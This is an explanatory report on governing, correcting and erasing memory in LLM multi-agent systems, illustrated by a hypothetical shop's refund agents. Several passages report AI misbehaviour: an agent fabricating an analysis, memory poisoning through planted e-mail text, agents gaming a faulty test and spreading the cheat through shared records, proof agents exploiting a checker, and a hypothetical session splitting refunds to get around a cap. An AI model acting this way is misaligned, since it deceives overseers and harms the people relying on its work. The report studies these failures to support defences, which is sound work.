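Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compare the process to breeding. Agents keep producing candidate memories, and some rule determines which of them survive to influence later work. A system that saves everything also has such a rule, even if nobody chose it deliberately. They distinguish four methods:

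| Method | Who or what decides | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Nobody; candidates go straight into storage | Quick and effortless | Plausible falsehoods persist |
| Written principles | Software applies principles that people wrote | Handles many candidates consistently | Misses whatever the principles omit |
| Automatic tests | A metric or test | Good at selecting for measurable performance | Raises the score at the expense of what it doesn't measure |
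| Human ratification | A person or committee | Can judge quality, coherence and differences between roles | Bottlenecks, bias, and matters the reviewer doesn't understand |

Without review, the rejected lesson, "Never offer more than 200 euros", would have entered memory. A written principle against stating amounts in lessons would have stopped it, but only if somebody had thought of that principle beforehand. An automatic test that counted withdrawn offers would have scored the lesson very highly, because an agent that followed it would rarely have to withdraw an offer. The manager noticed the problem because she knew about the exemption, but she can't read hundreds of candidate lessons a day.

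Cuadros and colleagues don't rank the four methods, because each suits different qualities and a shop can combine them. For example, *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that scores each candidate memory on five dimensions, including reliability and redundancy, before storage. A filter like this could remove duplicates and leave the manager with the lessons that need judgment.

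She also has less to review if only some memories are open to every agent. Cuadros and colleagues divide memory into four layers:

- Agent-local memory holds one agent's habits, tools and role. It is private unless somebody promotes an item from it. The billing agent might keep notes on how to phrase queries to the bank.
- Shared institutional memory holds what should influence more than one agent, such as the lesson about checking the limit. This layer needs evidence and explicit acceptance.
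- Archive memory holds old material, such as last year's chats. Agents can search it, and each item keeps its provenance, but nobody has to approve it.
- Project continuity memory holds the state of current work, for example that a customer will send a photo of her dishwasher tomorrow. Most of it is temporary.

Without the last layer, the note about the photo could become a general rule that customers must send photos. This design's shared layer also contains decisions, which the shop would keep in its ledger because they are binding.

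### The evidence from one running system

Cuadros and colleagues illustrate their proposal with records from one group of agents already in operation. In late April 2026, the group had 12 event records (10 ratified and two still proposed) and eight principles, all ratified by the operator. Before the review procedure existed, three false entries got into a file of automatic notes and were plausible enough to remain there until an audit. Nobody counted how many entries the audit could have covered, so the error rate can't be calculated.

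Later records show how the procedure was used. One version of the system's own register failed review because it had defects, and a revised version passed. A new agent joined and could read the shared events and principles, but kept a separate role and memory. Another agent then fabricated an analysis of a source it hadn't read. Review hadn't prevented this, but the operator recorded the incident and adopted a principle that agents should abstain when they don't know.

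Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows the review improved the agents' work. They had no similar group of agents without review, and they didn't measure how often the agents made mistakes before and after review began. The fabricated analysis doesn't show that review is useless either, since nobody knows how many such cases there would have been without it. The records mainly show that an operator can keep rejected and corrected memories visible in practice. Cuadros and colleagues call for a benchmark that compares unreviewed, automatically selected and human-ratified memory on the same tasks.

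### When agents save everything

An earlier experiment comes fairly close to that benchmark. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents that ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 or 180 solved examples. For every new task, the harness retrieved the most similar past tasks and showed the agent how it had handled them. The researchers varied only the rule for adding finished tasks to memory.

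| Rule for adding tasks | Health records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add only what passes a strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that saved everything did worse than agents that saved nothing new. The agents tended to copy what they had done in similar past tasks, so a wrong answer in memory led to more wrong answers, which were also saved. Review by a language model nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but in the driving task it did worse than saving nothing new.

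The strict check did best on all three tasks. Xiong and colleagues call it human evaluation, but simulated the human by comparing each result with the known correct answer. The shop's manager has no answer key, so her reviews would probably help less than the last row suggests.

Memory can also get worse even when every entry started out correct. Many systems merge new experience into existing lessons and rewrite them each time. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 abstract grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

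In another test, an agent could inspect, revise and delete its memories as it saw fit while it worked through a series of puzzles. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Three of the four models lost the entire benefit or ended up worse off, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept an eight-point lead. Measuring from the best results somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the researchers could identify each peak only afterwards.

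Zhang and colleagues found that models merged lessons from unrelated tasks and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. For example, after a dozen rewrites, "Look up the current limit and its exceptions" could become "Look up the limit". The running summaries in Srinivasan's experiment lost details in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes and merging them only when there is a reason to.

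But short lessons sometimes work better than raw episodes. In *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026), memory raised the share of solved programming tasks by 3.9 percentage points when it held short lessons and the agent searched only those from the same type of subtask. Replacing the lessons with raw records made the results significantly worse, as did searching all lessons at once. The shop should therefore keep short lessons for daily work and the log for checking and rewriting them.

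### Does memory improve later work?

The benefit of memory depends mostly on whether a task requires information available only from earlier sessions. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested agents with questions about a long history of events. Over the longer period, they answered 86.4% of the questions correctly with memory and 16.4% without history. The refund promise also requires such information, because a model cannot work out from general knowledge that the shop owes this customer 300 euros.

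However, most of that gain didn't require a memory system. Over short periods, giving the model the whole history worked at least as well as the best memory system. After nine weeks, which was more accurate depended on which model graded the answers. The memory system's clearest advantage was that it read about half as many tokens per question.

Programming tasks are a harder test of memory because an agent can find most of what it needs in the code. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 runs on 500 such tasks, with three memory systems in four configurations. Success rates with memory stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those without it, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated runs without memory.

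To find out why, they had a language model trace what happened to each memory that reached an agent. Most entries were irrelevant, and agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused. In two of the systems, most deliveries repeated text the agent could still see. Entries that agents did act on helped far more often than they misled. The shop's lesson could fail for the same reasons, so the manager should check whether agents look up the limit earlier, not just whether the lesson appears in their context.

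*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave memory a better chance of helping by having agents first solve earlier tasks from the same software project. It also blocked websites that might contain the solutions. With open web access, the agent often found the published fixes and solved 93% of tasks without any memory.

On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it succeeded in 35.3% of runs without memory and 42.6% with the best memory system. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, it succeeded in 94.0% of runs without memory. With memory, success on those 50 tasks averaged 94.9% across five systems when the history contained only related work, and 93.5% when it also contained unrelated work.

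These averages are the net result of larger gains and losses. On the hard tasks with related history, memory turned failure into success in 11.7% of cases and success into failure in 7.1%. In the failures that the researchers traced to memory, agents had typically followed an old solution without checking whether it still fitted. Agents that received the raw record of earlier work needed about a third fewer steps than those without memory, but read several times as much text.

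Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, designed tasks in six fields so that earlier work would be useful later. In one of them, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, and halfway through, somebody renames the tables. The benchmark compares each system's average score with its history, $\bar r_{\text{with}}$, to its score when it starts every task afresh, $\bar r_{\text{without}}$:

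$\text{gain}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieved. An agent that scores 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. The best gain in the study was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. When the same model kept a notepad instead, the gain was 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, the full history and a memory system called Mem0 produced nearly equal gains of about 20%, while ACE, the most expensive system in the study, reached 8.6%.

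The simple baseline that beats most memory systems in the study is a complete transcript of the agent's past, and every system did better with history than without it. The result is therefore evidence against elaborate ways of condensing history, but not against keeping it. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* that an agent managing its own plain text files ranked best across five kinds of task, ahead of eight memory systems.

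A long context alone isn't always enough. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), cites a test in which tasks depended on each other across several sessions. Agents completed over 80% of the tasks with active memory but only about 45% with just a long context. A shop with years of chats also can't rely on the transcript alone, because the chats would exceed any context window.

Who writes the guidance also matters. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents instructions that experts had written for a type of task, and the success rate rose on average from 33.9% to 50.5%. When agents wrote such instructions for themselves before starting, their success rate fell by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, partly because the instructions were wrong but confidently worded, and partly because writing them took effort away from the task.

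This supports human review, but automatic methods can match it when a test can grade the result. On the same kind of task, *Skill∞* (2026) reports a success rate of 60.7% with automatically optimised instructions and 56.4% with human-curated ones. In both studies, the guidance came from expertise or optimisation, not from an agent's ordinary working sessions, so the results are better evidence about what to store than about whether agents learn from experience.

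### Where the 39% figure comes from

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced two features in September 2025. The memory tool lets the model save files outside its context window and read them later. Context editing removes old tool results from the window as it fills up. On an internal set of search tasks with many steps, the two features together improved performance by 39% over the baseline, a figure often repeated as the effect of memory. Context editing alone improved performance by 29%.

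The 39% gain therefore came from context editing and memory together. If the baseline score is 100, context editing raises it to 129 and adding memory raises it to 139, so memory added 10 points, or about 8% of 129. Anthropic gives no result for memory without context editing, and that gain could be larger or smaller than 10 points. It also doesn't report the number of tasks, the scores, or whether the agents carried any notes from one session to another. In a single long task, an agent can use the memory tool to store information that no longer fits in the context window, which has little to do with learning from earlier sessions.

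*Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer on the trade site PPC Land, correctly attributes the 39% to the combination in its text, but its picture caption wrongly credits memory.

### Should agents share what they learn?

Most of these results concern agents that learn from their own past. Sharing memory has an additional benefit, because once one agent has made a mistake, all the others can avoid it. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that pooled their successful solutions and rules reached a 62% success rate after 50 questions each. A single agent would need 500 questions to gather that much experience.

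*XferAgent* (2026) compares agents using their own experience, shared experience or both. On 301 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, agents were right 46.8% of the time with only their own experience, 50.8% with only shared experience and 52.2% with both. Those percentages equal 141, 153 and 157 questions, so adding their own experience to the shared pool gained only four correct answers. Accuracy fell to 48.2% when experiences were not ranked by how well they had worked.

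Other teams of agents did worse when they shared memory. In *CoMem* (2026), agents scored 67.8 on a set of planning tasks without memory, but only 59.5 and 52.8 with two existing forms of shared memory. *CoMem* attributes the drop to unverified notes accumulating and specialised agents becoming alike. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, by Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), a team of programming agents scored 49.4 with private memory, 48.6 with shared memory, 48.0 with no memory and 46.9 with a mixture of private and shared memory. They suspect that agents retrieved lessons meant for a different role, as if the shop's billing agent followed advice on how to calm an angry customer. These differences are small, though, and come from one model in one setting.

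Systems that filter what they share tend to get better results. In *Learning to Share* (2026), selective shared memory made parallel teams faster and more accurate than teams without memory. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found it better to condense experience locally before sharing it, and to search by area of use before comparing wording.

Even a good filter doesn't solve the problem that agents with the same memory may fail together. Agents that run on the same model already do this to a large extent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly the agents' errors on 50 forecasting questions correlated. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents, a group of $N$ agents is worth about as much as

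$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$

independent ones. For ten agents on a Llama model, $\rho$ was 0.588, which makes them worth 1.59 independent forecasters. For a Mistral model, with $\rho$ at 0.833, the number was 1.18. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

Contact between agents can make this worse. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that interaction between programming agents hid and amplified their shared errors, and that mixing different models didn't prevent it. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), groups lost more diversity of opinion than the same agents did alone, and their opinions became more extreme instead of more moderate. These agents exchanged messages. A shared memory could plausibly have the same effect, but this has been tested less well.

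By a rough calculation, a reviewer has to catch about nine in ten harmful lessons for sharing to do no more harm on average than keeping lessons private. Suppose each of the shop's ten agents has a 5% chance per month of learning a harmful lesson, independently of the others. If they keep their lessons private, an average of half an agent is affected. If they share everything without review, the chance that at least one harmful lesson reaches all ten is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, so an average of four agents are affected. A reviewer who catches nine in ten harmful lessons cuts that chance to about 5% and the average to half an agent, though any harmful lesson the reviewer misses still reaches all ten.

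With $n$ agents, the reviewer has to catch roughly $1-1/n$ of harmful lessons for shared memory to do no more harm than private memory. This calculation is probably too favourable to private memory, because agents on the same model tend to learn the same wrong lessons anyway. It also assumes that agents follow every lesson they receive, but Xu and colleagues found that they often don't. Useful lessons spread the same way, so sharing can still be worthwhile if most lessons are good and the manager can withdraw a bad one quickly.

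"Check the limit before making an offer" is a good lesson for the shop's agents to share, because it is easy to verify and every agent that handles refunds needs it. "Customers who mention an earlier promise are usually mistaken" is riskier, because it would lead all ten agents to distrust the same honest customers. If a second agent checks large refunds, it should work from the log and the ledger without reading the first agent's lessons. It may still share the underlying model's weaknesses, but it won't start from the same mistaken advice.

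## What happens when the records are false, outdated or poisoned?

Suppose a lookup tool returns the wrong row, and the shop's agent concludes that order 841 arrived damaged. If the agent has no memory between sessions, the mistake costs the shop at most one refund, because the next session never sees that conclusion. But if the session saves its conclusion, a summary of the customer's history repeats it. Three weeks later, another session may treat the customer more generously because of that summary. If it logs a second refund, the next summary will include two records of trouble with this customer, both caused by the same faulty lookup.

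A filter on incoming messages would not catch this because, as Ding and colleagues point out, the source of the harm is already in the memory store and the customer's new message can be innocent. The session that made the mistake is over, and the later session has no memory of how the earlier one reached its conclusion.

### Six questions to ask of a stored item

Ding and colleagues propose asking six questions about anything an agent keeps. The table applies them to a note that a session copied from the shop's ledger before Monday's cap: "The agent may refund up to 500 euros."

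| Property | Question | Answer for the note |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits it to influence an action? | The manager, through ledger entry D0 |
| Scope | For which people, tasks, tools and times does it hold? | All refunds by the support agent, until Monday 18:30 |
| Mutability | Can somebody revise, replace or lock it? | The manager can replace it |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, and what happened to it since? | A session copied it from D0 |
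| Recoverability | Can somebody trace and reverse its effects? | Only if each payment links back to it |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | A policy |

Most memory systems store the sentence and little else, so a later session can't answer these questions. Ding and colleagues also list five invariants, which are properties that should hold whatever happens to the store:

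- An item influences an action only under a permission that is still in force, and permissions never silently widen (authority monotonicity).
- Merging or summarising never makes an item apply to more people or tasks (scope non-expansion).
- Summaries keep enough of their sources for somebody to check and revise them (provenance preservation).
- A deletion also reaches summaries, embeddings and other copies (deletion propagation).
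- Every action leads back to the records that justified it (rollback traceability).

An agent that keeps nothing satisfies all five automatically. Once a harness gives it memory, the harness has to maintain them.

### Can an outdated memory be worse than none?

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when facts reverse. In each of 50 runs, a simulated agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks without being told which tool the environment would accept. Choices that had worked kept working until the environment switched, and then they failed. Simple programs with fixed behaviour made the choices, so the differences between runs come from the memory method and not from variation in a language model's output.

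The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded during the full reversal, both in the simulation and in a version where the agent's tools processed real files.

| Memory method | Simulation | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Newest success replaces the older one | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Clear the memory after failures | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Revoke contradicted memories (TEPA) | 0.950 | 0.950 |

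Append-only memory did about a third worse than no memory, because the agent kept retrieving accurate records of a tool that no longer worked. Replacing old entries with new ones didn't help either, because that method saved only successes, and the agent had no new ones as long as it followed its old memory.

TEPA, the method that did best, files each memory under a key such as the type of task and counts later observations that confirm it ($s$) or contradict it ($f$). It estimates whether the memory still holds by

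$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$

and revokes the memory if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. On its own this would be slow, since a memory with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions. TEPA therefore also revokes a memory when fewer than 34% of recent outcomes support it, which can happen after three. Revoked memories stay in an archive for auditors, but the agent no longer retrieves them. When the researchers switched revocation off, success fell to 0.211.

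Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does net harm. If retrieval returns an outdated item with probability $\xi$, the agent follows it with probability $\eta$, and the memories that are still correct add a benefit $b$, then memory is worse than nothing when

$\xi\eta > b$

One of the tests did use a language model, which answered questions about facts that a text stated and later updated. It got 58.3% right with append-only memory and 89.0% with either TEPA or simple replacement. Revocation by counting is thus mainly useful when an agent has to infer a change from its failures. When the manager announces a new cap, the ledger can mark the old one as superseded at once. On questions that required several linked facts, TEPA's accuracy was only 4%. In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that also tried out memories before adopting them did no better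 overall than having no memory. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outdated memory harms performance than that memory with revocation improves it.

The same harm can occur with live models. In *When Memory Lies*, a 2026 study of agents navigating a simulated space, GPT-4o with an outdated memory succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. Without memory, it succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Checking each entry before use removed most of the harm, although having no memory remained competitive or safer for two of the other models.

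Letting a model edit the store is a risky alternative. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a method in which a model compares each new statement with the five most similar stored facts and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. For 13.3% of facts, the search results contained no version, because the model had deleted facts that the new statement didn't affect. Revoking an item is safer because someone can reverse it. Even when the store is correct, agents can still fail to act on what they retrieve. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved the latest value in 55 test episodes but acted on it in only 30.

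### False entries and planted memories

The conclusion about order 841 was never true, so no change in the world will contradict it. Review before admission may catch such an entry, but a reviewer who sees only a plausible sentence has little basis for judging it. Keeping the source helps more. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source did worse than an empty one, because the information needed to correct it was gone. Later results can also expose a bad entry. Xiong and colleagues suggest using them as free labels for the quality of stored experience. If the parcel comes back intact, for example, the shop should mark the records that led to its return.

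But sources are useful only if the agent checks them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave models an inherited rule whose source had since been withdrawn. The link to the source worked, but the models could check only a few links and often relied on the rule without checking it. Better methods of choosing which memories to check restored accurate decisions. It takes even less work for the shop's software to look up the status of every source before it loads an entry, since that requires a database query and no judgement by the model.

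False entries can also be deliberate. An outsider can put text into an e-mail or web page that the agent reads, hoping the agent will save it as a fact or an instruction. The effect may appear weeks later in somebody else's session. Summaries can make this worse by leaving out who said something. If "A customer writes that refunds need no approval" is shortened to "Refunds need no approval", a harmless record becomes a false rule. Users may not notice, because they rarely know what the agent has saved. An audit of 2,050 real memory entries, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking.

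The proposed remedy is to limit how the agent may use an item based on where the item came from. The harness records the channel each item came through, and anything derived from a customer's message keeps the customer's level of authority. The agent can then treat a customer's e-mail as evidence of what she wants, but not as refund policy, even after the e-mail has been summarised.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each new record as a draft that other agents normally can't see. The system then checks the draft's evidence and whether the draft is still valid, conflicts with other records or depends on anything that has been revoked. While a draft is pending, the system blocks irreversible actions such as refunds. On 90 test tasks with five language models, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that caused no downstream harm with any model. It beat the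 other eight methods with four of the models and tied with the best of them with the fifth, which was the strongest model.

The researchers designed those tasks around the failures that MemTX addresses, so the result is weak evidence about attacks they didn't think of. Even in its strictest form, the block requires only that the store contain at least one fully checked record, not that the refund be based on it. The shop would do better to require each refund to name the entries it relies on, and to check those entries. None of this helps if an outsider takes over the manager's account, because the source label will then be wrong.

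### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Over a holiday weekend, the manager lets the agent refund up to 1,000 euros without asking, and a session saves this permission in its notes. On Tuesday she restores the usual cap in the ledger, but the notes aren't updated, so every later session that reads them will treat the higher limit as current.

If the enforcement layer checks the ledger, it will refuse the payments, although customers may already have received the offers. The greater danger is a permission that works without another check of the ledger, such as a stored access key or a payment approved on Monday night and still waiting to go out. Ding and colleagues suggest numbering the versions of each permission. If the weekend's permission was version 7 and Tuesday's change made it version 8, the software refuses any payment approved under version 7. It has to compare the numbers when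 the payment goes out, because a check on Monday night would have passed.

Other designs in the survey make permissions expire automatically. In one, an agent's delegated authority lapses soon after the program that started the agent stops signalling that it is running. Another limits the number of uses instead of the time, since a fast agent can make thousands of payments in an hour. A third covers permissions that agents pass on to each other, and has formal proofs that authority narrows along the chain. There is much less work on withdrawing part of a permission that an agent has already passed on to others.

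Telling the agent about the change isn't enough. In a 2026 study by Zhou and others, cited by Ding and colleagues, agents that recalled a user's earlier correction still violated it most of the time.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

Later agents can also learn to do the wrong thing from records of finished work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

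When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But a third of team agents had already cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty, apparently because they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

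Rejecting a cheat afterwards helped only partly:

| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed (it rejected 171 of 172) | 34% |

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was recorded as accepted than after. With a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was recorded as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

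Resetting agents removed most of the effect of having seen an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen one were given a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The cheating spread through the record of other agents' work.

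Suppose one of the shop's sessions gets around the refund cap by splitting a refund, and the log marks both payments as successful. A later session that reads the log might conclude that splitting is acceptable. The log has to keep the payments for auditors, but the harness shouldn't show them to new sessions as examples of good work. It should also reserve the label "approved" for work that has passed a check the agents can't see. Vaid recommends such hidden checks but didn't try them, or test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops the cheating from spreading.

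The experiments don't show that shared records generally corrupt agents. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only available solution that worked. An agent that looks up a refund limit, by contrast, can succeed honestly. Most experiments planted the first cheat and used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat has lasting effects once it enters persistent shared memory.

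Something similar has happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents proving mathematical statements. One found a weakness in the proof checker that let fraudulent proofs through. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. In another incident, bad behaviour seems to have spread through a shared message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have influenced them less than it seems.

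### Do memory systems keep the necessary information?

Researchers have paid more attention to storing and retrieving memories than to repairing them. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored items and 200 with writing them, but only 88 with auditing and 66 with forgetting. None reported how often recovery from a corrupted record succeeded or what resources it required. The survey covers only selected work, but many of its searches targeted governance and recovery, which should have reduced the imbalance. The gap is also narrowing. The share of each year's works that touched on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

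Most benchmarks don't measure this side of memory either. According to *LEDGER* (2026), the well-known benchmarks LoCoMo and LongMemEval mainly score answers to questions and don't check whether the evidence behind an answer was current, trusted and not deleted. Ding and colleagues therefore propose an evaluation protocol, AOEP-v0. It feeds a system a series of events, such as a restart, a deletion request or an untrusted instruction, and then asks neutral questions about the current state. A program compares the answers with what the events require.

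In a pilot with nine such series, they scored duties (for example, reporting the current version of a permission or recording a deletion) separately from leaks (for example, revealing a deleted address):

| System | Duties met, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three stores of raw text | 7 each | 40 each |
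| Imitation of the memory system Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself | 3 | 36 |

The system without memory leaked nothing because it stored nothing, so a single combined score would be misleading. The three text stores used different search methods but failed the same duties, because none had a field for a permission's version or for a rollback. Mem0, which reduces events to short facts, lost even more of that information in this set-up.

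In a longer scenario, a customer asked for a refund and an untrusted chat message contained an instruction to redirect the money. The text stores let that instruction through to the payment step, while the reference program didn't. But the reference program was bound to do well because it implements the rules that the test scores. The language models in the pilot were also small, with at most eight billion weights in the main comparison. Nobody has yet tested whether adding the missing fields to Mem0 would close the gap.

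### Correcting one false entry

On Friday, an employee notices that the lookup had returned the row for order 814. By then, several records and actions rest on the mistake:

| Record or action | Rests on | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: order 841 arrived damaged | The faulty lookup | Revoke |
| Conclusion: the shop owes a refund of 120 euros | The finding | Revoke |
| Summary of the customer's history | The finding and older chats | Withdraw, then rewrite from the older chats |
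| Warning: this courier damages parcels | Four damage reports, of which two would be enough | Keep, since three reports remain |
| Collection of the parcel, booked for Monday | The conclusion | Cancel |
| Refund of 120 euros, paid on Thursday | The conclusion | Leave to the manager |

The software finds these items by following the links from the finding to whatever used it, then from those items to whatever used them. If $F$ is the false entry and $E$ the set of recorded links, the affected items are

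$C(F)=\text{Reach}(F;E)$

After someone deletes or changes a source, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, recommend withdrawing every affected item before repairing any. Otherwise, a session that starts during the repair could still read an old summary. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected items available after a source was deleted or changed. Withdrawal reduces this to zero if every link between the sources and the items derived from them is on record. However, many withdrawn items don't return. After corrections, the method restored 45% of the items it tried to repair on one benchmark and 33% on another, close to the most its repair tools could achieve.

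Correcting only the source would leave the harm in place. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, corrected false facts but left the conclusions drawn from them in memory. Accuracy on later questions was 90.7%, compared with 99.6% without the outdated conclusions. But only about a quarter of the items derived from a corrected fact were wrong. The courier warning, for example, is still correct. It needs two reports, so if the software recorded two of the sound ones as its support, the correction doesn't affect it.

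That saves a lot of work, and a language model was good at choosing which links to record. In the longest chains, the links it chose covered half of the downstream items but led to at least 95% of the wrong ones. The same number of links chosen at random led to about two thirds of the wrong items. But the test used yes-or-no facts and conclusions with exact rules. A customer summary has no such rule, so the shop should probably withdraw it in every case.

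The last two rows of the table concern actions, which revoking a record doesn't undo. The MemTX software marks a reversible action for compensation and records an irreversible one as having leaked out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this only logs the obligation, so a person or program still has to cancel the collection. For the refund, the manager can only ask for the money back or accept the loss.

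Restoring Wednesday's backup would also remove correct entries from Thursday, including the record of the refund. A new session could then issue the refund again, and the payment provider might treat it as a new request because the wording would be slightly different. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a fixed number that the provider accepts only once, and by storing the list of completed payments separately from the data it restores.

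Missing links are the most serious weakness of all these methods. If Thursday's session read the finding and wrote "be generous with this customer" without recording why, following links from the finding won't lead to that note. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a method that follows links and marks each affected item as superseded, in need of checking or of historical interest only. When they removed the link-following step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which wasn't statistically significant. The benchmark supplied all the links, so the test didn't measure how many a working agent would record.

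### Append-only records and the right to erasure

These corrections leave the false finding in the log, because the accountant needs it to see why Thursday's session paid. But suppose the customer asks the shop to delete her data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, with exceptions such as records that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. A log that accepts no deletions can't comply, and deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks verification from that point on.

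One compromise is to keep the customer's data outside the chain. Instead of the entry $e_i$ itself, the chain then covers a fingerprint of it:

$c_i=\text{SHA-256}(e_i \,\|\, r_i), \qquad h_i=\text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$

Here $r_i$ is a long random number that the shop stores with the entry. To erase the entry, the shop deletes $e_i$ and $r_i$ but keeps $c_i$, so anyone can still verify the rest of the chain. An entry like "order 841, 120 euros" is easy to guess, so without $r_i$ in the hash, somebody could hash every likely order and amount until one matched the fingerprint.

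Another compromise is to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy the key on request. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable, as long as no copy of the key survives. Either method leaves behind a fingerprint or encrypted text, which a regulator may still regard as personal data.

Deleting a fact from the log is easier than deleting it from the summaries, embeddings and shared lessons that may also contain it. Letting old memories fade from search results doesn't delete them, and Ding and colleagues cite work in which indirect questions brought back supposedly forgotten information. The links that help with corrections also help with deletion, since they lead to the copies. But Ding and colleagues found no work that carries a deletion through entries, indexes, summaries and later actions and then proves that nothing is left. Removal is harder still if a company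 has trained a model on the data, which is another reason not to train models on refund promises.

Erasure also weakens accountability. If the shop deletes the whole entry for Thursday's refund, the accountant can verify that an entry existed and that nobody altered the others, but she can no longer tell whether the payment followed the rules. The shop can limit this loss by deciding in advance which fields an audit needs. It could store the amount, the rule, the approval and a random case number separately from the customer's name and chat, and log any deletion as a new entry that omits the deleted content. If the law allows the shop to keep the payment record, the shop can then erase the chat and still show the accountant whether the refund followed the rules.

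## Can an agent that forgets be deterred by sanctions or reputation?

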